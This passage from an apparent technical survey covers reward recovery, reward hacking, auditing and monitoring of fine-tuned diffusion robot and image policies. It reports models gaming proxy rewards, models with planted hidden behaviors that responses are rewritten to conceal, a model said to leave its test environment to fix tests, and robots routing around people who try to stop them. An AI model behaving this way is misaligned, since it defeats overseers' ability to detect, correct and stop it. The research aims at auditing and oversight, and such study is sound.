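They also show that this matters in practice by training new agents on two Robomimic tasks, Square and Transport, with the energy of an imitation policy as the reward. With the raw energy, progress stalled early. When they subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in each state, success came close to that of agents trained on the simulator's detailed reward. The subtraction only removes each state's constant, which in the running example turns 2a + c back into 2a. They attribute the improvement to rewarding transitions between states, but the formula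 contains no next state. The reward still lacks information about which states are better, and the best results came from adding the simulator's success signal.

Small score errors have a limited effect on the rankings within a state. Ji and colleagues prove that if the score is off by at most η everywhere, the comparison between two actions is off by at most η times the distance between them. In the running example, with η = 0.1, the comparison between actions 0 and 2 could be wrong by at most 0.2, while the true gap is 4. The choice of noise level matters more. Reading the energy at a noise time of 0.1 instead of 0.001 lowered the new agents' success on Square from 95% to 78%.

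### From long-run value to reward

A Q-value includes all the reward that follows an action, so it can be high because the action itself is rewarded or because it leads to later reward. Knowing where each action leads is necessary to separate the two, but not sufficient.

Suppose each action a puts the robot at position a, the discount factor is 0.9, β = 1, and the KL penalty applies at every step. The policy is N(2,1) wherever the robot starts. Two different rewards explain it:

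- The robot earns 2a − 2 for its action, and its position doesn't matter.
- The robot earns 2.22s − 2 for being at position s, and its action doesn't matter.

Under the second reward, moving one unit further right adds 2.22 to the reward at the next step, or 2 after discounting. This is the same slope as under the first reward, so you can't tell from the policy which of the two it was trained on. The best policies for the two rewards can differ if the environment changes. For example, if a wiring fault reverses the motor, so that action a puts the robot at −a, the best policy is still N(2,1) under the first reward but becomes N(−2,1) under the second.

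Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how large this ambiguity is for policies that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, which amounts to having a uniform base policy. For any function v(s) at all, the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

makes π the optimal policy and v its value function, where λ is the temperature. With a base policy, log(π/base) takes the place of log π. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 reward values, of which the policy determines 30 combinations, leaving 10 free. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that ambiguity of this kind remains even with unlimited data.

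Cao and colleagues also show that two policies trained on the same reward, with different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, usually determine the reward up to a single constant. In the example, retraining with a discount factor of 0.5 would give N(2,1) under the first reward and N(1.11,1) under the second. This doesn't help much with an audit, because a developer who can rerun the training already has the reward, and an outside auditor usually has only one policy.

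The alternative is to add an assumption. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first fit a Q-function whose slope matches the score of a diffusion policy trained on expert demonstrations. They then learn the missing constant for each state from recorded transitions, aiming to keep the implied rewards small and the value at zero once an episode has ended. Averaged over six simulated tasks, the recovered reward correlated at 0.77 with the true reward, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method.

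The preference for small rewards suits many benchmark tasks, where most steps give little or no reward, but it can't identify the true reward in general. In the two-reward example, choosing the reward with the smallest average square would give roughly 1.1a + s − 4.2, a blend of the two, whichever one was the true reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also selects one representative reward by least squares. Its finite-data guarantees are about how accurately that representative can be estimated.

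### Without the base policy

If the base policy is missing, an auditor has to assume one, and the answer depends on the assumption. For a fine-tuned policy N(2,1) and β = 1:

| Assumed base policy | Difference in scores | Apparent objective |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | 2 − a | 2a − a²/2, best action 2 |
| N(0,1) | 2 | 2a |
| N(2,1) | 0 | none |
| N(3,1) | −1 | −a |

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a uniform base policy. Here, that assumption leads us to count the base policy's tendency to stay near zero as part of the objective, and the last row even has the wrong sign. When the base policy is unknown, almost any objective fits, because dividing the fine-tuned policy by exp(Q/β) gives a base policy that would explain it, provided the result can be normalized. This ambiguity is much larger than one unknown constant per state.

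A substitute for the reference is sometimes available. For Diffusion-QL, someone with its dataset could train an imitator. For CFGRL, the same network with a blank label can serve as the reference. Flow Q-Learning has an imitator, but its deployed one-step policy has no score from which to subtract the imitator's.

### Audits of language models

Language models assign an explicit probability to every token (a word or part of one), so the log ratio between the fine-tuned and base models can be computed without integration. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) studies models that follow hints about the answer to a question, including the effect of training that rewards the hinted answer with a KL penalty toward the base model. At the optimum, this training adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer, where R is the reward. With R/β = 2, a base model that picks the hinted answer 10% of the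 time would pick it 45% of the time after training, and one that picks it 50% of the time would pick it 88% of the time. The paper therefore separates the base model's response to a hint from the change that training adds, which can't be measured without the base model.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits (raw token values before conversion to probabilities) of a fine-tuned model and its base on 1,000 samples of ordinary web text to find the tokens that fine-tuning raised most consistently. In one test model, developers had planted hidden habits based on what reward models supposedly favor. The tokens found included "Liter", which matches a planted preference for writing out the names of units. A difference in logits equals the log ratio plus a constant for each context, so it has the same limitation as a difference in scores.

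Rare outputs are a problem in both settings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that the long tail of low-probability tokens distorts the raw log ratio, and corrects for this by weighting each token by its average probability under the two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow task is also visible when a model's internal activations are compared with those of its base model.

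Comparisons of this kind are useful partly because asking a model about its behavior may not work. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors, includes instructions for rewriting responses so that they never hint at the planted behavior. A diffusion policy can't answer questions, but the robot it controls can also act normally in every state an auditor checks. If fine-tuning changed the policy's actions in only one of 10,000 states, the extraction loss would average that difference with 9,999 zeros, and the network ρ could miss it with almost no penalty.

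## Detecting and undoing a wrong objective after training

An auditor who recovers an objective exactly still has to check whether it was the right one. Training usually maximizes a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. In the running example, suppose the true value of an action is 2a − a²/2, but the critic has learned only the 2a term. The critic's average value for a policy N(m,1) is then 2m, while the true average is 2m − (m² + 1)/2.

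| Policy | Temperature β | Critic's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | none (base policy) | 0 | −0.5 |
| N(2,1) | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| N(4,1) | 0.5 | 8 | −0.5 |
| N(6,1) | 1/3 | 12 | −6.5 |

A moderate tilt toward the critic's score raises the true value, but a stronger one keeps raising the score while the true value falls below its starting point. Researchers call this reward overoptimization or reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) defines a proxy as hackable if a policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the original policy.

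### Better scores and worse images

Most measurements come from image models, where researchers can easily score the same picture with several reward models. He et al. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a policy gradient on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and arrangement. They then scored the results with HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, and measured how much pictures generated from the same prompt differed.

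| Model | GenEval (trained on) | HPSv3 (not trained on) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the model achieved a near-perfect proxy score but got worse on every other metric in the table. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this damage, but the model's GenEval score was 14 points lower than the unpenalized model's after the same number of training steps. GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy score looks suspicious, and the model trained with it matched the unpenalized model's score. Its HPSv3 score was still slightly lower than before fine-tuning.

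Reward training can also make a model worse at tasks the reward doesn't measure. When He and colleagues trained the same model to write legible text in its pictures, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, used this kind of comparison to test for overfitting. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward model and plotted its score against another's. If the second score stalls or falls while the first keeps rising, the diffusion model is overfitting to the first reward model. DDPO learned faster with 100 updates per round of samples than with 2, but it also overoptimized more. When they compared several methods at the same aesthetic score, about 7, images from DDPO and from a backpropagation method had converged on similar styles, backgrounds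 and sunlight.

One method trains a critic for partly denoised images and periodically resets some of its neurons. Resetting the active neurons reduced overoptimization more than a KL penalty did, but resetting the dormant ones increased it. This suggests that some of the overoptimization develops in the critic during training, in addition to any caused by flaws in the reward model.

Some gains come without exploiting a flaw in the reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) found no evidence that its improvements came from more reward hacking than in its baselines, although one preference score fell late in training. *PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking as unresolved for diffusion models.

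### Losing variety with a correct reward

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that maximizing average reward without a penalty leads to a model that always produces the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. Because this holds for any reward, even a perfect one, an overseer who sees variety disappear can't conclude that the reward was wrong. They call this reward hacking too, but it's a different fault from the one in the table above. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes the two, using "semantic collapse" for images that no longer show what the prompt asked for and "diversity collapse" for images that all look alike.

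The training algorithm also affects how varied the images are. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), PPO produced the least varied images for all four animal prompts, while the paper's own method, LOOP, reached higher rewards and kept more variety.

A robot that can do a task in several ways has a backup when one of them fails. If a block can be pushed around the left or the right side about equally well, a policy that has kept only the left route performs about as well as one that has kept both, until something blocks the left side.

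### Robot policies trained on wrong preferences

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) tested robot policies on deliberately corrupted feedback. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from language models that needs no reward network. Like the relative reward, it estimates how much better one action is than another from their log ratios, log(π/base), and it computes each ratio by summing over the denoising steps. Training raises the ratio for the run a person preferred and lowers it for the run they rejected.

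A flipped label trains the policy toward the behavior the person rejected, and ordinary DPO keeps training the policy to match every label. RoDiF counts how many comparisons the policy satisfies and mostly stops updating the policy once the count passes a fraction 1 − γ of the total, where γ is a guess at the share of wrong labels. With 100 comparisons and γ = 0.3, about 30 can remain unsatisfied.

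In a version of the Avoid task, the base policy could reach the finish line by passing the obstacles on either side, and Vatsa and colleagues chose the left side as the preferred one. They compared each of 20 left-side runs with each of 20 others, for 400 comparisons, and flipped a random share of the labels. The table shows the percentage of runs that took the preferred route, which was 20% before fine-tuning.

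| Method | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| CPO | 69 | 70 | 71 |
| IPO | 63 | 47 | 58 |
| SimPO | 43 | 9 | 21 |

The other three are variants of DPO. SimPO did worst, and its success rate at reaching the finish line also fell from 43% to 10% when a fifth of the labels were wrong. This may be partly because SimPO doesn't compare the policy with a base policy.

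RoDiF's lead is probably smaller in practice. On this task, Vatsa and colleagues set γ according to the true share of wrong labels, which nobody would know if real people gave the labels. The errors were also random. Each run appeared in 20 comparisons, so at the 20% error level about four of its labels were wrong, and the correct ones outweighed them. A person who consistently misjudges one kind of movement would make errors that don't cancel. On a block-sorting task, the share of runs following the preferred order rose only from 23% to 38%, even with clean labels. On a block-pushing task it rose from 20% to 68%, while overall success fell from 58% to 53%.

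When more than half of the labels were wrong, the fine-tuned policy adopted the opposite preference, which is the correct response to the data it received. This reversal would be hard to notice from success rates because, in Avoid, a run that passes on the wrong side still counts as a success if it reaches the finish line.

### What an overseer can log

With run-time guidance, the system already computes the objective's value and gradient at every denoising step, so recording them takes almost no extra compute. In the running example, the log shows a push of 2α at each step. If the sign is wrong, the log shows −2α, and a monitor could stop the action before denoising finishes. The log also helps detect behavior that appears in only one state out of 10,000, because it records an unusually large push the first time the robot reaches that state.

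Logging the objective's value can't reveal that the objective is flawed, though, because a flawed objective gives some bad outputs high scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with a visible defect such as a duplicated limb. The models gave the clean image the higher score only 39% to 68% of the time, counting ties as half. One of them, based on an object detector, scored the two images equally in 143 pairs. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which doesn't generate images by diffusion, but diffusion researchers also use these reward models.

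Comparing the proxy with reward models that have different weaknesses helps detect a wrong objective. He and colleagues compute a warning signal for each image by taking the share of the batch it outscores on the proxy and subtracting the average share it outscores on two other reward models. An image that outscores 90% of the batch on the proxy but 20% and 30% on the other two gets a signal of 0.65. This also works after training, since it needs only the outputs and the reward models. It fails when the reward models all miss the same defect. Hong and colleagues found defects in the images after training on each reward they tried, including a combination of two. A reward model built from about 200 labeled examples of the specific defect picked the clean image 80% of the time.

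Once the objective has been trained into the weights, an overseer can work from the robot's behavior and whatever the developer saved. If the developer saved the base policy, a monitor can run both networks on the same noisy action and log the difference between their scores. In the running example, this difference is again 2α, the quantity used to obtain the relative reward, so the log matches the one guidance would have produced. Running both networks takes about twice as many network calls, and the difference, like the relative reward, also includes side effects of training.

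The size of the difference is easier to monitor than its direction but gives the overseer less information. N(2,1) and N(−2,1) are both 2 nats from the base policy, although one follows the objective and the other follows its opposite. The measured size also depends on the reference model. GARDO replaces its reference with a copy of the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, so that the penalty doesn't limit training. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, four rounds would take the running example to N(4,1), which is 8 nats from the original policy, but the logged divergence would never exceed 0.5.

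He and colleagues reset the reference because a penalty that keeps a model near known behavior also limits what it can newly learn. They trained a model on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked it for ten objects. The original model got this right 1% of the time, a model trained with a strong fixed penalty 9%, and one trained with GARDO 38%.

A saved critic shows the objective used in training, but the trained policy may not match it. In the running example, the target policy under the critic's objective is N(2,1), but SQAM's shortcut produces about N(1.25,1). An overseer should therefore compare the critic's scores with the robot's behavior.

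### A plan as a forecast

If an action policy generates eight actions at a time and the robot executes ten per second, an overseer can see only the next 0.8 seconds of planned movement. A trajectory model such as Diffuser also predicts states, which the overseer can check before the robot moves. That check is useful only if the predictions are accurate, and optimizing the plan can make them less accurate.

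Suppose action a takes a robot to position a + u, where u is random slippage from N(0,1), and the trajectory model has learned this correctly. The reward is twice the position, with β = 1. Tilting whole plans toward reward multiplies their probability by

exp(2(a + u)) = exp(2a) · exp(2u)

The actions in the plans now come from N(2,1), as intended, but so does the slippage. The plans end at position 4 on average, because the tilt favors plans in which slippage pushes the robot forward. The real slippage still averages zero, so the robot reaches position 2 on average. Guidance and fine-tuning both have this bias when they score predicted states.

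Training on the reward the robot actually receives after carrying out the action avoids this, because that reward depends on a but not on the slippage the plan predicted. The tilt then affects only the actions, and the average plan correctly predicts position 2. A policy gradient has the same property on average, but it has no term that keeps the predictions accurate, and changes to weights shared by actions and states could still distort the predictions.

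An overseer can measure the bias by logging each predicted position next to the real one. In the example, the prediction is too high by 2 on average and individual errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so ten runs would usually be enough to detect the bias. Only the next state gives a fair comparison, because Diffuser makes a new plan after every action, and the later part of an old plan can differ from what happened simply because the robot changed course.

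If the developer kept the base trajectory model, the overseer can use it for a second forecast by holding the planned actions fixed and predicting the states with the base model. In the example, it predicts position 2 because reward training hasn't biased it. For an action policy, a separately trained dynamics model like the one in DynaGuide can make the forecast. Its predictions are most trustworthy when it isn't also steering the robot, because guidance favors actions whose outcomes the model overrates.

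### Restoring the base policy

The simplest way to undo fine-tuning is to reload the weights saved before it began. This restores the base policy's behavior exactly, but it also discards everything useful the robot learned during fine-tuning. It works only if someone saved those weights, which isn't guaranteed even in research. *Reward Score Matching*, for example, couldn't compare its images with one baseline's because the original checkpoints had been lost.

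Some methods keep the base policy as a by-product:

| Method | Base policy after training |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | never existed; an imitator has to be trained from the dataset |
| DPPO, all steps trained | lost unless someone saved it |
| DPPO, last steps trained | frozen original still handles the early steps |
| FDPP, RoDiF | original serves as the reference during training |
| QAM, Flow Q-Learning | separate imitation network, which keeps learning from the data |
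| CFGRL | same network with a blank label |
| IDQL, Policy Decorator, DSRL | unchanged and still in use |

Leaving the base policy unchanged makes a wrong objective easy to remove but doesn't prevent one. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (*Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, 2025) freeze an image model and train only a small network that sets the guidance weight. They still add a second loss because maximizing the reward alone could lead to reward hacking.

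### Removing or scaling an adapter

Developers of large models often train an adapter instead of the full network. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 32, training changes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. Deleting the adapter restores the original network exactly, unless someone has merged the two. GARDO's image experiments use LoRA, so the original model remains available even though the training reference changes.

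An adapter can also be scaled by a factor c between 0 and 1, so that the weights W + c · (adapter) give a network between the base and fine-tuned ones. Jena and colleagues show that, if the training loss is convex near the fine-tuned weights, the scaled network minimizes the same loss plus a penalty on distance from the base weights. In the running example, if the policy's only weight is its mean, c = 0.5 turns the fine-tuned N(2,1) into N(1,1).

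Scaling works less cleanly in real networks. Jena and colleagues scaled down the adapters on two image models that they had fine-tuned by backpropagating from a reward model. By one common measure of similarity to the base model's images, scaling did about as well as their own method. But the scaled models covered less of the base model's variety, especially Stable Diffusion XL, the larger of the two. Once training has merged several kinds of image into one, shrinking the weight change doesn't fully separate them again.

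Their alternative mixes the outputs of the two networks while sampling:

score = g · (base score) + (1 − g) · (fine-tuned score)

The weight g goes from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end. Early steps settle the composition, so the base model produces varied layouts and the fine-tuned model then fills in details that score well. This gave the best trade-off between reward and variety in all the paper's comparisons. In a study, 36 participants rated images made this way as more varied and of higher quality than those from the fine-tuned model alone. The method doesn't remove the objective, because the fine-tuned model controls the last steps. DPPO's option of training only the last steps divides denoising in a similar way.

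### Interpolating weights on robots

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, applied the same arithmetic to a large robot model:

merged weights = (1 − c) · (weights before) + c · (weights after)

They first documented the forgetting in simulation, where they took a model that already knew 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on about 45 demonstrations of a new one. As training went on, the model improved at the new task but lost its ability to do the old ones. With too much training, it got worse at the new task too.

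The merged policies did as well as the fine-tuned ones in the scenes from the demonstrations and kept the old skills. On real robots, success in unfamiliar scenes was about 40% higher on average than with the best earlier fine-tuning methods. Merging only the language-model part of the network was often enough.

This is encouraging for forgetting, but it is weaker evidence about undoing a wrong objective. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned by imitation on a task they wanted the policy to learn, and chose c by testing in a separate scene. If an objective with the wrong sign has moved the running example to N(−2,1), c = 0.5 gives N(−1,1), which keeps half of the wrong shift. Only c = 0 removes the shift completely. Setting c = −1 would give N(2,1) in this one-weight policy, but the argument about convex losses covers only values between 0 and 1.

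### Retraining on a corrected objective

If the fine-tuned policy has also learned something worth keeping, the developer may prefer to correct the objective and train again. The result depends on which policy the KL penalty uses as its reference. Suppose the first round used the objective 2a, the correct objective is −2a, and β = 1. Retraining with a penalty toward the original base policy gives the intended policy, N(−2,1). A penalty toward the fine-tuned policy gives the base policy, N(0,1), because the second round only cancels the first.

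Lost variety is also hard to recover by further training. If the first round reduced the right-hand route from half of all runs to one in 1,000, a method that learns from its own samples will rarely sample that route, however much the new objective rewards it. Starting again from the base policy restores the route immediately.

RoDiF's results suggest that redirecting a base policy can take little data if the policy still produces varied behavior. In the block-pushing task, training on 10 preferred and 10 rejected runs raised the preferred behavior from about 20% of runs to 76%. The strength of the penalty had to be chosen carefully. In tests on Avoid, a strong penalty preserved the policy's old behavior, and a very weak one made its movements rough enough to cause collisions.

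## Does fine-tuning give the policy a goal of its own?

An imitation policy predicts what a demonstrator would do next. Under guidance, a critic steers this predictor toward actions the critic rates highly, but the predictor alone would still imitate. After fine-tuning, the network produces highly rated actions without the critic. This change may suggest, but does not establish, that the goal has moved into the network and that training has turned a predictor into an agent.

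Whether that conclusion holds depends on what it means for a network to carry a goal:

- Its behavior may be easy to predict for anyone who assumes it pursues the goal.
- It may adapt, so that if its actions began to have different consequences, it would choose different actions that still serve the goal.
- It may represent possible outcomes internally and use them to search for an action.

A robot that is only predictable may do something useless when its surroundings change. A robot that adapts will get around obstacles, possibly including a person trying to stop it, and one that searches may find actions that were never rewarded in training.

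The claim also holds only if the policy had no goal before fine-tuning. N(0,1) in the running example had none, but the demonstrators in Robomimic were trying to put a can in a bin, and a policy that copies them well behaves as if it had that goal too. For most real robots, fine-tuning strengthens or redirects behavior that already looks purposeful.

### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of an organization concerned with AI risk, Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given their data. According to the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool then reports that action to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out.

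By that definition, a guided robot is already an agent, because its motors carry out whatever the sampler produces. Fine-tuning doesn't change this. Either system could serve as a tool if it showed each planned movement to a person and waited for approval. But the fine-tuned policy would be a worse tool, because it can only list candidate movements, while a guided system can also show the critic's score for each.

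The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to systems that learn by reinforcement and act on their own, because those systems will be more intelligent, efficient and economically valuable. Robot policies fit part of this argument, since a fine-tuned policy doesn't have to compute guidance at every step, and in the simulated kitchen it completed sequences that the base policy never did. These advantages explain why developers will want to train objectives into the weights, but they don't show what the weights contain afterward.

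*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples are language models, such as an OpenAI model that left its test environment to repair broken tests. A network that outputs the next second of arm movement has far fewer ways to show initiative, so these examples are weak evidence about it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a tool can find may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since the tool is one of its owner's most useful resources. Finding that plan requires reasoning about its own uses, and a grasping policy has no obvious way to do that.

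### Optimized for a goal, or optimizing for one

Hubinger and colleagues point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that a system optimized for something doesn't necessarily optimize for anything itself. Training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier doesn't generally optimize anything when it labels a picture. The paper calls a trained network that does run its own optimization a mesa-optimizer, and the learning algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the base optimizer's.

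In fine-tuning, the base optimizer is PPO, QAM or whichever algorithm updates the weights. Is the denoising network a mesa-optimizer?

The best argument that fine-tuning could give the policy a goal of its own is that it trains on consequences. Imitation teaches a network which action followed which observation, and a critic or reward adds information about what happened next. If situations vary enough, a network that works out consequences should do better than one that stores a response to each situation, so training would favor the former. The corrective movements that policies fine-tuned with DPPO make during furniture assembly fit this argument, but a stored response to a misaligned leg would also produce them.

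The argument also leaves out how much optimization the guided system was already doing. Guidance searches by following the objective's gradient from one denoising step to the next, and IDQL searches by choosing among candidate actions. Both searches are explicit in the code. Fine-tuning trains the results of such a search into the network, which then produces similar actions without running it. This replaces an explicit search with a computation that may or may not be a search.

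### Reward as a teacher, not a target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against assuming that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a peg-insertion robot of this kind would rather trigger the success sensor without inserting the peg than insert it and get no reward.

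Turner later specified that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, a category that includes DPPO. In DPPO, the reward multiplies a gradient during training and is not used afterward, and the policy never receives it as an input. If the robot never triggered the sensor without inserting the peg during training, no update pushed it toward doing so.

The argument is weaker for methods that follow a critic's gradient. If the critic overrates an action nobody has tried, Diffusion-QL can pull the policy toward it. This makes training more like active pursuit of the critic's score. Once training ends, though, the policy can't look for new ways to raise that score.

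*Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* makes a related distinction between the measure that drives learning and the states a system acts to reach. A system that stops learning at deployment still acts to reach those states, but the measure no longer changes its behavior, as it would in a system that keeps learning. π∗0.6 falls in between, since Physical Intelligence retrains it between rounds of experience.

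### A prediction after good news

The reward-tilted policy can also be interpreted as a Bayesian posterior, without assuming that anyone is pursuing a goal. Suppose the base policy represents your belief about which action a demonstrator took in state s. You then learn that the action turned out well, and the probability of a good outcome given action a is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β). Bayes's rule multiplies your earlier belief by that factor and rescales it, which gives exactly the reward-tilted policy. Korbak and colleagues made this argument for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole trajectories.

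Updating a belief, with no reward involved, can produce almost the same distribution as fine-tuning does in the running example. If the initial belief about some quantity is N(0,1) and a very poor sensor, whose error has a variance of 1,000, reads 2,002, the updated belief has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.999. This is nearly identical to the fine-tuned policy N(2,1). You therefore can't tell from the distribution alone whether it came from a reward for large actions or from a sensor reading of a large value.

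The Bayesian reading is exact only at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. DPPO has no penalty toward the base policy, though this may matter less than it seems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives similar results to stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. It also mentions evidence that, at the same divergence, a penalty yields more proxy reward than early stopping but no more true reward.

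A larger problem appears when outcomes are random. Suppose β = 1 and the base policy chooses equally often between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or −3 with equal probability. The critic assigns a value of 1 to the safe action and 0 to the gamble, so the tilted policy picks the safe action 73% of the time. Now consider a predictor conditioned on the outcome being good, where the probability of "good" is proportional to exp(reward). It weights the gamble by about 10 on average and the safe action by 2.7, because the exponential gives a reward of 3 a large weight, so it predicts the gamble 79% of the time. Fine-tuning on Q matches Bayesian updating only if the evidence concerns the action's average value, which is an odd thing to condition on. When outcomes are random, policies trained on expected value therefore behave more like decision-makers than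 like predictors of successful runs.

Where the equivalence is exact, one distribution has two accurate descriptions, and choosing between them requires evidence beyond the policy's usual behavior. So even an exact equivalence doesn't show that the policy lacks a goal.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea of a predictable goal into a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works like this:

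1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each level of success the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. In the simplest case, this policy is proportional to exp(k·U), where U is expected utility and k measures competence.
3. Choose the k that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compute the average log-probability it gives them.
4. Subtract the log-probability under purely random choice.

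A mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the goal explains the behavior, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

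For the robot with two routes, the right route is worth 1 and the left is worth 0. The base policy chooses each route equally often and scores 0. With β = 0.5, the tilted policy goes right 88% of the time and scores 0.33. In this limited sense, fine-tuning gives the network a goal it lacked. But the guided system also scores 0.33, as does an imitator whose demonstrators went right 88% of the time. A relative reward has a similar limit because it describes how two policies differ without showing that either network represents the reward.

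MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small gridworld where an agent walks along a cliff to a goal while the wind sometimes pushes it. For an optimal policy and a goal one square wide, the score was 37.8. Widening the goal to three squares reduced it to 16.8, because more policies then do well by chance. When the method had to find the utility function instead of being given it, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The policy always walked to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its behavior better. An auditor looking at a fine-tuned robot could likewise infer a goal narrower than the real one.

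The measure is also sensitive to how a policy fails. A policy that acted randomly on 10% of steps scored only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. This is probably because MEG models an imperfect agent as one that avoids its worst mistakes, and random mistakes don't follow that pattern.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy looks maximally goal-directed if the utility function rewards its own actions, so the utility function has to concern outcomes. Their goal-directedness score covers only the situations the policy currently encounters. Two nearly identical policies can therefore get very different scores if they act differently in the first state and end up in different situations.

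### The devaluation test

Animal psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether a behavior depends on a goal or merely fits one. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know that the lever provides it, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press. *Place vs. Response Learning* traces this use of the method to work by Adams, Dickinson and others in the 1980s. After training, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, often by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill. The behavior is goal-directed if the rat then stops pressing the lever, and a habit if it continues.

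The experimenter gives no food during the test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that this prevents the animal from learning anything new from the outcome. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers let mice fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavor they had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavor they had earned, which indicates that they were pressing to get it.

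A companion test, which psychologists call contingency degradation, changes the action's effect rather than the outcome's value. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses a lever, and the animal then presses less.

Flipping the objective in the running example from 2a to −2a amounts to a devaluation test. The guided system adjusts on its next action, but the fine-tuned policy doesn't adjust at all, so by this standard the fine-tuned policy has a habit.

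This result makes guidance look better than it is, though. If the guide is a learned critic, it stores long-run values learned when the outcome was still rewarded. Changing the reward has no effect on the robot until someone retrains or replaces the critic. Only a guide that predicts outcomes and scores them separately, as DynaGuide does, responds immediately.

| System | When the reward changes | When actions have new consequences |
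|---|---|---|
| Guidance through a dynamics model | next action changes | no change until the model learns them |
| Guidance by a learned critic | no change until someone retrains the critic | no change until someone retrains the critic |
| Fine-tuned policy | no change until someone retrains the policy | no change until someone retrains the policy |

The test is also unfair to the fine-tuned policy. The rat learns that the food has gone bad, but the frozen network receives no information that the developer's goal has changed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that inadequate devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits, and a change that never reaches the network is close to the extreme case. A fair test would need an input that reflects the change. Without one, a policy that sees only the last few observations and learns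 nothing while it runs cannot respond to it, so the result is known in advance.

The comparison with animals is also limited because repetition alone doesn't reliably produce habits in them. Many studies find that actions still depend on the outcome after long training, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to create habits in people through repetition. An animal can keep its knowledge of outcomes alongside a practiced response, whereas a fine-tuned policy has that knowledge only if it happened to learn it in training.

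### Would the policy change if the world did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water as well as a plug designed for it, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

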